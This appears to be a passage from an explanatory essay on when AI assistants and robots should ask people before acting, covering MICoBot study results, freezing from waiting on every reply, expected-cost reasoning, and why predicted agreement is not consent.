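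Eighteen people each worked with both MICoBot and a robot that relied on a language model alone for its decisions. MICoBot finished 78% of its tasks, compared with 28% for the other robot. Estimating a person's willingness to help probably contributed little to this gap, because the other robot failed mainly because it took on steps it could not do. In 80 simulated trials of each version, MICoBot succeeded 51 times with the estimate, 50 times without it, and only four times when it could not start a conversation. The simulated person did slightly less of the work when the robot used the estimate.

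People accepted 55% of MICoBot's requests at first and 86% after negotiation. The researchers had told participants that they would occasionally help the robot, so people at home might refuse more often. People in the workspace trials, similarly, often did not return a robot's cooperation. People can also agree to repeated requests because they are tired of being asked.

### When asking becomes freezing

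An assistant that will not act until everybody has answered can freeze even while it keeps sending messages. Suppose it asks all eight people about the meeting, and each has a 0.8 probability of replying within a day. The chance that all eight reply within a day is 0.8⁸, or 17%. Waiting for every answer therefore brings back the problem that first made the assistant give up. If it asks about ten slots, it also needs 80 answers.

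The assistant can ask far fewer questions if it checks the calendars first. With ten slots and independent conflicts, there is a 95% chance that at least one slot has no more than one conflict. In that case, the assistant needs to ask at most one person, who will move the conflict with probability 0.8. It can see from the calendars whom to ask, and by asking, it avoids having to guess whether that person is willing to move the conflict.

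Another option is to let people adjust to one another directly. *Togedule* (2025) describes a scheduling poll that adapts how it displays the group's availability. Its designers see the poll as a complement to automated assistants. In a group chat, even a useful question from an assistant interrupts everyone, so *GroupGPT* (2026) treats deciding whether to speak as a separate problem and provides a set of group chats for testing it.

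The expected-cost approach can help an assistant decide when to ask before acting. Suppose an unwanted booking has a cost of 100 and a question that would prevent it has a cost of 5. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of an objection is above 5%. If the assistant can easily reverse the booking, which lowers its cost to 20, asking is worthwhile only when that chance is above 25%, so a good undo function lets the assistant act more often without asking.

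An assistant can undo its own action, but not what people have already done because of it. If somebody cancelled a dental appointment to attend a meeting, deleting the meeting does not bring the appointment back. Colleagues who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted. An assistant that counts every calendar change as reversible will therefore ask too rarely before acting.

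### Permission is not a prediction

Suppose a manager's assistant is 99% sure that an intern will give up her lunch break for a meeting. Even if the forecast is right, she has not agreed to anything. Whether the assistant needs her agreement depends on whose time it is and who may decide how she uses it, and the assistant cannot determine either from her past behaviour.

An assistant that predicts who will agree to reschedule can also shift the burden to people who find it hard to refuse. If a director has a 0.3 probability of agreeing to move a conflicting meeting and an intern has a 0.9 probability, an assistant that picks the slot most likely to be accepted will inconvenience the intern. Better predictions would make it do this more consistently. The simulated robot that dashed at shy pedestrians had the same fault.

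Yang, Zhu and colleagues test how an assistant handles conflicting instructions, and tell it to follow whoever has more authority. They stress that this ranking is part of the test, not a recommendation. In real use, they argue, authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent that others can check, and users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

Writing the rules down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. When the researchers gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and stated this plainly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while three other models hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently relied partly on the titles. It would be safer for the calendar to enforce who may move which meeting and whose agreement a move requires. The assistant can then use its forecasts to choose among the moves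 it is allowed to make.
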